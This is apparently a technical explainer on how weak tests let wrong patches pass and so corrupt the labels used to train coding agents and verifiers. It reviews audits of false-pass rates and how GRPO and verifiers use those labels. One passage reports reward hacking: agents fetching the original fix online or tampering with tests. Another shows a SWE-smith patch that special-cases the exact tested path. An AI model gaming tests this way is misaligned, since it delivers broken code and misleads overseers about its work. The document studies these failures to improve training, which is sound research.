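# How wrong patches that pass weak tests affect the training of code verifiers and coding agents

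## How does a test result become a training label?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code in a software project. It then submits a patch, which is a proposed change to the project's code. Training an agent takes many thousands of judgments about which patches are good. Human review is too slow and expensive to supply them, so developers rely on automated tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected value. An attempt counts as a success if every test passes with the patch applied, and as a failure otherwise.

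Developers use a test's pass-or-fail result to pick examples for the agent to imitate, to train other models to judge patches, to reward the agent during reinforcement learning, and to score the finished agent. But tests check only some of a program's behaviour. Tests are weak if they accept some patches that leave the issue unresolved or break something else, and a wrong patch that passes them can become a positive training example.

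### The parts of a task

Most training tasks follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Projects on the code-hosting site GitHub list bug reports and feature requests as issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a set of changes that the maintainers review and can merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and looked for merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

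A script then splits each pull request into two parts. The changes to test files become the hidden tests, and all other changes become the gold patch, which is the developers' own fix. The task also includes a snapshot of the code from just before the pull request. The agent receives the snapshot and the text of the issue, but not the gold patch or the hidden tests.

The builders sort the tests by running them on the code without the gold patch and then with it. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so it represents the change requested in the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that existing behaviour still works. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, points out that these labels describe a test relative to one pair of code versions. The two runs determine the label, so nobody has to read the test and decide what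 it is for. A patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the output counts as failed.

The pass-to-pass list is usually much longer. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), a later benchmark in several programming languages, the averages across 376 tasks are 4.8 and 211.5. A task may therefore have many tests that check existing behavior but only one or a few that check what the issue requested.

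From here on, we use an invented example in which a date parser accepts only four-digit years. Someone files an issue requesting support for two-digit years as well, with 69 to 99 meaning 1969 to 1999 and 00 to 68 meaning 2000 to 2068. The developers write a fix and add one test, which checks that "99" gives 1999. Two agents then attempt the task. Patch A follows the rule in the issue. Patch B puts "19" in front of every two-digit year, so "05" becomes 1905 instead of 2005. Both patches turn "99" into 1999 and still handle four-digit years correctly, so both pass every test. Patch B is an incomplete patch because it handles the tested case but not everything in the issue.

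### What the admission check leaves out

Before adding a task to a training collection, the builders check that its tests work. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes a large collection whose builders ran each task's tests without the fix (the "empty test") and with it (the "gold test"). They kept a task if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 10,169 of 23,389 candidates. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used much the same check to build SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 training tasks from 11 Python projects.

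This filter removes tasks that nobody could run or solve. But it runs the tests only on the old code, which is known to be broken, and the gold patch, never on a wrong patch. The year parser task passes because the old code rejects "99" and the gold patch returns 1999, so it goes into the collection with its single test. A second test on "05" would have caught Patch B, but nothing in the procedure prompts anyone to write one.

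Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, offer a plausible reason why such gaps are common. The person who writes a pull request's tests already has the fix, and usually wants to keep that bug from coming back rather than to reject every possible wrong fix. When Liu and colleagues tried wrong patches on tasks that had passed the usual check, at least one wrong patch earned full reward on nearly a third of the tasks. The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* that in its own task pipeline, tests that fail before the fix and pass after it may still not match the instructions.

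Synthetic tasks have the same problem. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) starts from working code, introduces a bug and keeps the result if at least one test that used to pass now fails. A language model then writes the issue from the code change, the failing test and its output. Here the working version comes before the broken one, but the validation still compares only those two versions.

The check also doesn't try a second correct patch. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a paper on automating task construction, gives an example from the Python library attrs. The gold patch introduces a function named `to_bool`, and the updated test file imports that exact name. On the old code the import crashes, so every test in the file fails before any of them has tested the program's behaviour. After the gold patch, all 21 pass. The task therefore passes an automatic check, but an agent that wrote a correct function under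 another name would fail the tests. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this and dropped tasks whose logs showed such naming errors. Filtering tasks by only the overall result of the test run, an option considered in *SWE-Factory*, would keep them.

The two kinds of gap can occur in the same test. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of tests written by language models, includes a test that fails on the buggy code and passes with the reference patch, as an admission check would require. Over a pool of other candidate patches for that task, it accepted 49.1% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones. (The project's official tests decided which patches counted as correct, so these figures carry whatever errors the official tests have.)

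### False passes and false fails

Research on automated program repair calls a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it meets the actual requirement. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains this distinction and adds that a correct patch can look different from the gold patch. In one study it cites, researchers judged 177 patches correct, 45 of which differed in syntax from the developers' version. Comparing a patch with the gold patch line by line would therefore be a poor replacement for running tests.

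Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is correct** | True pass (Patch A) | False fail |
| **Patch is wrong** | False pass (Patch B) | True fail |

Papers often call a false pass a false positive and a false fail a false negative. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, an audit of SWE-Gym, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found examples of both. In a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, the hidden test relies on a private method and a private flag that the issue never names, so a correct fix without them fails. In a task from the data-analysis library pandas, a model's patch passed every original test even though it ignored the `into` option. The auditors exposed the mistake by running a script that used the option.

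Three quantities describe how far one can trust the tests. The true-pass rate, $t$, is the share of correct patches that pass. The false-pass rate, $f$, is the share of wrong patches that pass. For training, the quantity of most direct interest is the share of passing patches that are correct, since the passing patches are the ones that become positive examples. That share also depends on $c$, the proportion of all submitted patches that are correct:

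$$\text{share of passing patches that are correct} = \frac{c\,t}{c\,t + (1-c)\,f}$$

Suppose the tests pass 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. If half of an agent's patches are correct, about 82% of its passing patches are correct. If only a tenth are correct, the figure drops to 33% with the same tests. So a larger share of the patches labeled as successes will be wrong when a weak agent attempts hard tasks than when a strong agent attempts easy ones. The share of wrong patches that pass, or the false-pass rate, is also different from the share of passing patches that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate the second share at about a quarter, but calculating the false-pass rate from it would require knowing how many wrong patches failed.

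These rates are averages over many patches, but Patch B passes every time the tests run, as will any other patch that makes the same mistake. This error is systematic. It depends on the task and the patch, so rerunning the tests does not correct it. Random errors, where an unrelated accident flips the label, would tend to average out over repeated runs.

An ordinary false pass like Patch B happens because the tests have a gap that the agent did not look for. An agent can also exploit the grader deliberately, which is a form of what the Qwen Team calls reward hacking. Instead of solving the task, it might fetch the original fix from the internet or tamper with the tests.

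### Four uses of one label

The simplest use of a test result is to choose runs for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected examples. Pan and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt SWE-Gym tasks, kept 491 runs whose patches passed, and trained an open model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Coder, to imitate them. The share of tasks it resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Runs that pass tests are therefore useful training material, but the tests were the only basis for selection. A run that ended in Patch B would have entered the training set just as one that ended in Patch A would, and the model would have learned to reproduce its reasoning and commands as well as its final edit.

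Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that a run will help in training. Pan and colleagues had their fine-tuned model attempt the tasks, collected 868 passing runs, and trained the base model on these together with the original 491. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset, compared with 15.3% when trained on the 491 runs alone. They suspected that the training method and the strength of the base model were responsible. The experiment does not isolate label errors, so it can't show whether false passes contributed to the drop.

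The same paper puts the label to a second use, training a verifier. A verifier is a model that scores patches or whole runs for correctness. Pan and colleagues assembled 1,318 passing and 1,318 failing runs and trained a model to answer YES to the former and NO to the latter. To score a new run, they compare the probabilities of the two answers. If $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the log probabilities of YES and NO, the score is

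$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y} + e^{\ell_n}}$$

which is simply the probability of YES once all other answers are set aside. With 16 attempts per task and the verifier choosing among them, the resolved share on SWE-bench Verified reached 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts passed on 42.8% of tasks, so there was room for better choices. In the year example, the training set would label both patches YES. Tests also grade the verifier's choices afterwards, so a verifier that somehow learned to prefer Patch A to Patch B would earn nothing for it in the results.

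In reinforcement learning, the label becomes a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, makes several complete attempts at a task, known as rollouts. Each rollout earns 1 if all the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise. Some recipes add further conditions. Liu and colleagues, for example, give zero to any rollout that ends without an explicit submission or contains a malformed tool call. Such conditions apply to how the agent produces a patch, and Patch B satisfies them as easily as Patch A. Unlike in fine-tuning on a fixed collection of runs, the policy keeps producing new patches and the tests keep labelling them, so any false pass can affect the patches it writes next.

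Finally, tests score the finished model. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass a benchmark's tests. Researchers normally take the benchmark tasks from projects outside the training set so that the model can't remember the answers. This does not fix weak tests, because the benchmark's tests also come from pull requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own results, pass@1 cannot show whether a policy has started to write fewer wrong patches that pass. If training led a model to write Patch A instead of Patch B on every task of this type, its pass@1 would not change.

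### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many of the reinforcement learning experiments on coding agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it as a less compute-intensive variant of an older method called PPO. Both methods need a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on a given problem, to distinguish a good attempt from an easy problem. PPO trains a second large model to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead has the model being trained attempt the same problem several times, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Training then makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

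The size and direction of the push is called the advantage. For rollout $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but the advantage is where the test result enters.

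With rewards of only 0 and 1 the formula becomes simpler, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows. If a share $q$ of the group passes, then

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

If four of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Rare successes therefore count for more, which makes sense if they are real successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Liu and colleagues train without this division.

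If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) The labels therefore provide GRPO with a learning signal in that round only if the group has mixed results.

Suppose the policy attempts the year-parser task eight times. Three rollouts end in Patch A, one ends in Patch B, and four crash on "99". The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four passing rollouts get an advantage of 1 and the four failing ones get −1. The original form of GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in its output, so the line that puts "19" in front of the year gets the same advantage as the line that applies the cut-off.

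## How often do tests accept wrong patches?

In the year-parser example, one of the four passing rollouts was wrong, and real training data can be about as bad. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, and their counting rule leaves out some kinds of error. Audits of other collections give figures as low as 2%, while some counts of weak tasks exceed 50%. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted and how much proof they required before calling a patch wrong.

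### Passing patches in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, attempt each of 512 SWE-Gym tasks eight times. They had earlier checked 2,001 tasks for tests that reject correct fixes, found this error in 1,091, and chose the 512 from tasks that passed the check. The attempts produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, across 432 of the 512 tasks.

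Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then labelled each patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. They saw the issue, the surrounding code and the patch, but not the gold patch or the tests. A model that labelled a patch incorrect also had to write a counterexample, a script demonstrating the error. The auditors ran these scripts on the original code, the code with the gold patch and the code with the candidate patch. They counted a patch as a false pass only if both models had labelled it incorrect and at least one script gave the same output on the original code and the gold-patched code but a different output on the candidate-patched code.

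By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were false passes. Both models labelled another 36.6% correct. The remaining 37.3% are undetermined, including 172 patches that both models labelled incorrect but whose errors no script confirmed. The share of wrong patches would range from 26.1% if no undetermined patch were wrong to about 63% if all of them were.

The 26.1% figure isn't a strict minimum, although Zhang and colleagues call their rule conservative. Two of them examined 15 of the confirmed false passes without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 of the 15 to be wrong and the other 12. Fifteen patches is a small sample, but the result suggests that some of the "confirmed" cases are debatable. In the other direction, each rejected one of 15 patches that the models had labelled correct.

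The false passes were spread across many tasks, with at least one on 224 of the 432. They made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches, whether few or nearly all of a task's attempts passed. In a sample of 300 passing patches that models wrote during reinforcement learning on these tasks, 87 (29%) were also false passes by the same rule.

The audit's requirement that the original code and the gold patch agree lets it find regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work, but makes it miss incomplete fixes. The pandas patch that ignored the `into` option meets the requirement because the option worked before the patch and still works with the gold patch. Patch B from the year example would not meet it, because on "05" the old parser raises an error and the gold patch returns 2005. No script that tries "05" can satisfy the requirement, so incomplete fixes like Patch B would most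 likely have ended up among the undetermined patches.

### Runs that developers used for fine-tuning

The November 2026 version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) corrects several figures from the first version and adds sets of agent runs that had already been used for training. The largest set comes from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers released 5,016 runs that they had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each run because its patch passed the tests, so any wrong patch that passed became a positive training example.

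Rajan recovered the patches from 3,973 runs and set aside 280 that matched the gold patch. Rajan then took one run per task from the rest, in 12 projects, which gave 873 runs with a usable result. For each task, a language model wrote a probe, a script that calls the changed code on several inputs and marks which inputs the issue describes. Rajan compared the probe's results under the agent's patch and the gold patch.

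The results differed on at least one input in 530 of the 873 runs (60.7%), and on an input that the issue describes in 169 runs (19.4%). A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of all runs). It judged 91 to be harmless, for example because the output came in a different order or format, and 18 to be unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

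A second model that had not seen the first review agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviews must agree, or 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases. Rajan later extended the search to the other released runs and brought the total to 324 wrong fixes among the 5,016, or about 6.5%.

The same procedure gave similar or lower rates on two other datasets. In the fine-tuning runs released with R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real commits, the first review judged 26 of 485 probed runs to be wrong (5.4%), and the second confirmed 25 of them. Rajan also sampled rewarded Python rollouts from Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026. Of the 384 with a usable result, 9 were wrong (2.3%), though the search was lighter and the final review stricter than for the other datasets. One of two screening models flagged eight more rollouts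 as wrong, but these never reached the final review. Counting all eight would raise the rate to 4.4%.

These audits miss nearly the opposite kind of wrong patch from the kind SWE-Gym misses. Rajan sent a patch to review only if it behaved differently on an input the issue describes. In the SWE-smith sample, another 361 runs differed from the gold patch only on other inputs, and nobody reviewed them. Many of those differences are probably harmless, but the unreviewed runs would include patches that did what the issue asked and broke an unrelated feature. So 6.9% mainly measures how often patches fail to do what the issue asked, while 26.1% measures how often they break existing behaviour.

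### Tasks whose tests let a wrong patch through

Liu and colleagues counted tasks instead of patches. They started with 17,861 tasks from the R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE collections, all of which had passed the usual admission check. For each task, an agent wrote a few plausible wrong patches, such as a fix that handles the reported case but not the general one, and scored them with the program that computes rewards in training. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), at least one wrong patch received full reward.

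Tests accepted a wrong patch in 21.8% of tasks in SWE-rebench V2, 28.1% in R2E-Gym and 35.5% in Scale-SWE. Tasks in SWE-rebench V2 tend to have several tests, and slightly more of these tasks had tests that rejected a correct patch that differed from the gold one than had tests that accepted a wrong patch.

One task from the imaging library Pillow is to fix `ImageOps.invert`, which crashes on images with only black and white pixels, so that it returns the image with every pixel flipped. The only test that decides the reward calls the function on such an image but doesn't check the output, so a patch that returned the image unchanged got full reward. The task passed the admission check because the old code crashes on this test and the gold patch doesn't.

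Finding one wrong patch that passes does not show how many of an agent's passing patches are wrong, because an agent in training may never write that patch or may write it in half of its attempts. The count of tasks with weak tests could also be too high, since Liu and colleagues relied on a model to classify patches as wrong. When they later used the same model to strengthen the tests, it classified 281 of the 5,351 tasks as not having weak tests. But the count could miss other tasks, because failing to find a wrong patch that passes doesn't prove that none exists. It also leaves out another 307 tasks with weak tests, which Liu and colleagues filed under a different defect because the gold patch itself did not fully fix the issue.

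Rajan also reports task-level rates for several benchmarks, ranging from under 2% to 57.8% depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote the patches.

### False passes on benchmarks

Researchers noticed wrong patches passing tests in benchmarks before they measured the problem in training data. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues read the passing patches of one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, and found that some were wrong. They covered only one agent because reading patches by hand takes a long time.

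That same year, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen SWE-bench, which produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The developers looked for vague issues and for tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue. Those are mostly reasons a correct patch might fail. A task with a clear issue and fair tests could pass the screening even if the tests checked too little of the required behavior, so "Verified" does not mean that the tests reject wrong patches.

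*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' passing patches, and two of them examined the cases where the results differed. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests (15.7%) were wrong. On the 23 affected tasks in Lite, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. Both percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so neither is an estimate for the whole benchmark.

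Some wrong patches passed because of errors in reading the test results, rather than gaps in the tests. SWE-bench uses a small program, the parser, to extract from the test log which tests passed. When a log entry for the web framework Django ran over two lines, the parser sometimes took the description on the second line for the name of the test. One task's list of required tests therefore included "Regression for #9362" instead of the actual test. Yu and colleagues repaired the parser and found that 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified had passed because of such errors. Counting each patch once, the repaired parser and new tests together exposed 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had recorded as successes.

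*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives the most careful estimate for Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands), and 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data, and Django's existing decoding function could no longer read the result. The patch passed the selected tests, but a test in another file caught the error.

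Wang and colleagues next built a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that no developer test covers. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. To see how many of these patches were wrong, the researchers compared each patch in a sample of 77 with its issue, gold patch and test results. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51.

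From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. (28.6% of 29.6% is only 8.5%, so the estimate apparently also includes patches that failed the full set of developer tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged.) Wrong patches therefore raised the agents' scores by 6.2 or 6.4 percentage points; the paper gives both figures. The estimate counts none of the 51 unsettled patches as wrong, so the true share could be much higher. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later project, *SWE-ABS* (2026), strengthened the tests of Verified until they rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed.

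### What the wrong patches get wrong

IBM's SWE-1.0 agent wrote an incomplete fix for Seaborn, a Python library for charts. To resolve the issue, `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to data, had to handle missing values in `x` and `y`. The agent's patch removes missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. It passes the original test, in which both lists have missing values. Yu and colleagues added a test in which only `x` has a missing value. On that test, the agent's patch raises an error because the lengths differ, while the gold patch fits the curve.

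A patch that causes a regression can look like a complete fix to someone who reads only the issue. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating an ordinary two-dimensional point failed when automatic evaluation was off, with an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. The gold patch keeps the check and corrects it. Wang and colleagues caught the difference with a test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate.

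Special-casing means that a patch checks for the tested input and treats it differently from everything else. In one of the SWE-smith runs, the test checks a particular path into a nested data structure, `root[4]['b'][2]`, and the agent added a line that skips any path containing exactly that text. Rajan lists this patch among the wrong fixes that had gone into the fine-tuning data. It contains no attempt at a general fix, whereas Patch B applies a general rule and a reader could mistake it for an honest attempt.

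Regressions and incomplete fixes seem to be much more common than special-casing. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly wrong, 11 were regressions, six were partial fixes, three made harmful unrelated changes, and two contained plain programming errors. Wang and colleagues did not need a category for special-casing. Among the nine wrong rollouts in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were partial fixes or regressions. The other two ignored the issue and passed because the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request. Both samples are small, and the agents that Wang and colleagues studied are now old, but most of the false passes look like ordinary mistakes that the tests didn't cover.

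The SWE-Gym audit's 26.1% leaves out incomplete fixes, which were about a quarter of the wrong patches in this sample. If they are as common in SWE-Gym, the figure misses a sizeable group of wrong patches.

### Why the figures range from 2% to over half

| Audit | What the rate counts | What makes a patch wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Distinct passing patches | Two models agree and a script shows a regression | 26.1% |
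| Rajan, SWE-smith | Passing runs used for fine-tuning | Different result on a case in the issue, and a model judges it wrong | 6.9% |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | Passing runs used for fine-tuning | As for SWE-smith | 5.4% |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | Rewarded rollouts | As for SWE-smith, with a stricter review | 2.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, three collections | Tasks | A model writes at least one wrong patch that passes | 30.0% |
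| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches of three agents | People judge a sample of patches that differ from the gold patch | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches on 26 tasks with weak tests | An added test fails and people agree | 15.7% |

Two of these audits cover R2E-Gym, but one counts tasks and the other counts runs. Liu and colleagues got a wrong patch past the tests on 28.1% of its tasks, while Rajan judged 5.4% of the probed runs to be wrong. Both figures can be right, since a weak test does no harm in a run where the agent writes a correct patch. SWE-Gym shows a similar gap: 52% of the tasks with a passing patch had at least one false pass, but false passes were only 26% of the patches. The number of tasks with a false pass can only go up as people try more patches on each task.

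The SWE-Gym figure counts distinct patches, so it overstates how much of the reward goes to wrong patches if correct attempts tend to produce the same code. For example, if seven of eight attempts at a task produce the same correct patch and one produces a wrong patch that passes, half of the distinct patches are wrong, but only an eighth of the rewarded rollouts are.

The share of wrong patches is much lower than UTBoost's 15.7% when it is calculated over a single top agent's passing patches. The best agent on Verified at the time, from Amazon, was credited with solving 55% of the 500 tasks, or 275. Yu and colleagues found that seven of those patches, about 2.5%, were wrong. They found three wrong patches from the second-best agent.

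A still larger part of the spread comes from treating "differs from the gold patch" as "wrong". Two good patches can behave differently where the issue doesn't specify the behaviour. In the R2E-Gym runs, about three quarters of the probed patches differed from the gold patch on some input, compared with about 61% in SWE-smith, yet a smaller share were judged wrong. Rajan attributes this to the gold patches, which in R2E-Gym are real feature commits that can be written in many valid ways, while in SWE-smith they only undo a small inserted bug.

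On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer coding benchmark, the share of passing patches found to be wrong depends on how strict the standard of proof is. Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from the benchmark's five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on something that the task's instructions state. Two models independently judged 47 of the 1,344 to be wrong (3.5%), and a final, stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9%). An audit called TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. It writes tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps the tests that the reference passes. The two studies did not use the same attempts and models, but the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% probably reflects the standard of proof more than the patches.

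All of these rates depend on the agent's success rate as well as on the dataset. The patches from SWE-Gym came from a small model that passed about half of its attempts. A model whose training pushed it towards merely passing the tests could produce more false passes on the same tasks.

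## What does a verifier learn when some of its "correct" examples are wrong?

A verifier's training data doesn't mark which of the "correct" examples are wrong patches that passed the tests. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the distinct passing patches were wrong, and a verifier trained on them would learn to approve patches it should reject. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the verifier can predict which ones are. It can still learn to rank correct patches above wrong ones if the errors are random, but if the tests keep accepting the same recognisable kind of wrong patch, it learns to prefer that kind.

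### The score estimates the chance of passing

A common way to train a verifier is with cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident mistakes most. If the verifier gives a patch the score $s$, the loss is $-\log s$ when the patch passed the tests and $-\log(1-s)$ when it failed. Now take all the patches that look alike to the verifier, and suppose a share $q$ of them passes. Their average loss is

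$$L(s) = -q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$$

The slope of this curve, $-q/s + (1-q)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s = q$. So the best possible score for these patches is the share of them that passes. (Training on equal numbers of passing and failing runs, as Pan and colleagues did, shifts all the scores but keeps their order, provided each group is a random sample.)

Correctness affects the score only through the tests. Let $t$ and $f$ again be the shares of correct and of wrong patches that pass, and let $c$ now be the chance that a patch with these visible features is correct. A patch can pass because it is correct and the tests accept it, which has probability $ct$, or because it is wrong and the tests accept it anyway, which has probability $(1-c)f$. Adding the two gives

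$$q = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every kind of patch and $t$ is larger than $f$, then $q$ increases linearly with $c$, so ranking patches by $q$ gives the same order as ranking them by $c$. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same formula with rates that can differ between examples. If the rates do differ, ranking by $q$ may give a different order.

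### The same tests can preserve or reverse a ranking

Suppose the verifier can tell two kinds of patch apart. General fixes change the rule for every input, and 80% of them are correct. Narrow fixes add a branch for the input reported in the issue, and 40% of them are correct. The tests pass 95% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones, whichever kind they are. The verifier's ideal scores are then

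$$q_{\text{general}} = 0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.81$$

$$q_{\text{narrow}} = 0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.53$$

The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 28, but general fixes still score higher than narrow ones. That is enough for a verifier that picks the best of several attempts, but not for one that accepts every patch scoring above 0.5, because narrow fixes also score above 0.5 and most of them are wrong.

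Now suppose the tests check the reported input and little else, so that 90% of wrong narrow fixes pass. Nothing changes for general fixes, but the score for narrow ones becomes

$$q_{\text{narrow}} = 0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.90 \times 0.6 = 0.92$$

The verifier's ranking reverses once the false-pass rate for narrow fixes goes above about 0.72. The new ranking is correct by the standard the verifier was trained on, because narrow fixes do pass more often.

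False fails can distort the ranking too. If general fixes often use a different function name from the one the hidden tests call, their true-pass rate might fall to 0.6. With the false-pass rate back at 0.25 for both kinds, general fixes would score 0.53, the same as narrow ones.

In the year-parser task, patches like A all pass, and so do patches like B, which turn "05" into 1905. Here $t$ and $f$ are both 1, so $q$ is 1 for every value of $c$, and the labels don't show which patch is better. If an unrelated fault such as a time-out occasionally made a patch like A fail but happened not to affect patches like B, the wrong patch would get the higher score.

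But a verifier trains on many tasks, so its score for Patch B also depends on whether similar patches passed the tests on other tasks. If half of the tasks where this mistake is likely had a test for an input like "05", patches like B would pass only about half the time. The verifier could then learn to rank Patch A higher, even on a task where both patches pass. So a gap in one task's tests may do little harm to the verifier unless most other tasks have the same gap.

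### When a verifier can outgrow its labels

The most favourable theoretical results assume that label errors are random. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies labels that flip independently, with one probability for positive examples and another for negative ones. The two probabilities must add up to less than 1, which here means that $t$ is larger than $f$. The best classifier for the noisy labels then differs from the best classifier for the true labels only in its cut-off. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.25$, for example, the best classifier for the noisy labels accepts a patch once its chance of being correct exceeds about 0.36, rather than 0.5. If the error rates are known, the cut-off can be corrected. On an artificial dataset, methods that correct for the noise kept their accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

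Random errors have no pattern that a verifier could apply to a new patch, but a large neural network can still memorise them one at a time, which can damage what it has learned. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that models often learn meaningful patterns early in training and overfit the wrong labels later. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) points out that some theoretical guarantees assume a model's prediction is independent of the noisy label, given the true label. A network that has memorised its noisy labels breaks that assumption.

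False passes are systematic, whereas studies of noisy rewards usually assume random errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of short programming exercises, points out this difference. But systematic errors mislead a verifier about new tasks only if the wrong patches share a feature it can recognise.

There is some evidence that wrong patches that pass weak tests share recurring kinds of mistake. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, includes a manual analysis of 100 patches that the original tests accepted and the new tests rejected. It classes 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes that handle the main case but miss edge conditions. A missing edge case might be visible in a patch, but "logic error" is a broad category, and the analysis does not show that a model could identify these patches by reading them. Some of the 100 may not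 be wrong, since the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the gold patch.

Menon and colleagues prove that wrong labels do not change the best classifier, even if the chance that a label is wrong varies between examples, as long as that chance is the same for positive and negative examples and always stays below one half. Weak tests don't meet these conditions, because tests that accept 90% of wrong narrow fixes do not also reject 90% of correct ones. When the error rate depends on both the example and its true label, the ranking is not guaranteed to stay the same, even if correct patches pass more often than wrong ones. In the example where the ranking reverses, correct narrow fixes pass at a rate of 0.95 and wrong ones at 0.90.

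The ranking still holds under a stricter model, in which labels are least reliable where the true answer is most uncertain. This model describes human labellers reasonably well, since they make more mistakes on hard cases. To imitate them, Menon and colleagues took images of handwritten sixes and sevens, kept those that a linear rule could separate with some margin, and flipped 30% of the training labels, mostly near the boundary. An ordinary linear model trained on these labels still classified 94.5% of the clean test images correctly. Tests don't tend to make their mistakes on hard cases. Anyone who tries "05" can see that Patch B is wrong, but the tests label it correct every time.

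### Do strong models copy weak labels?

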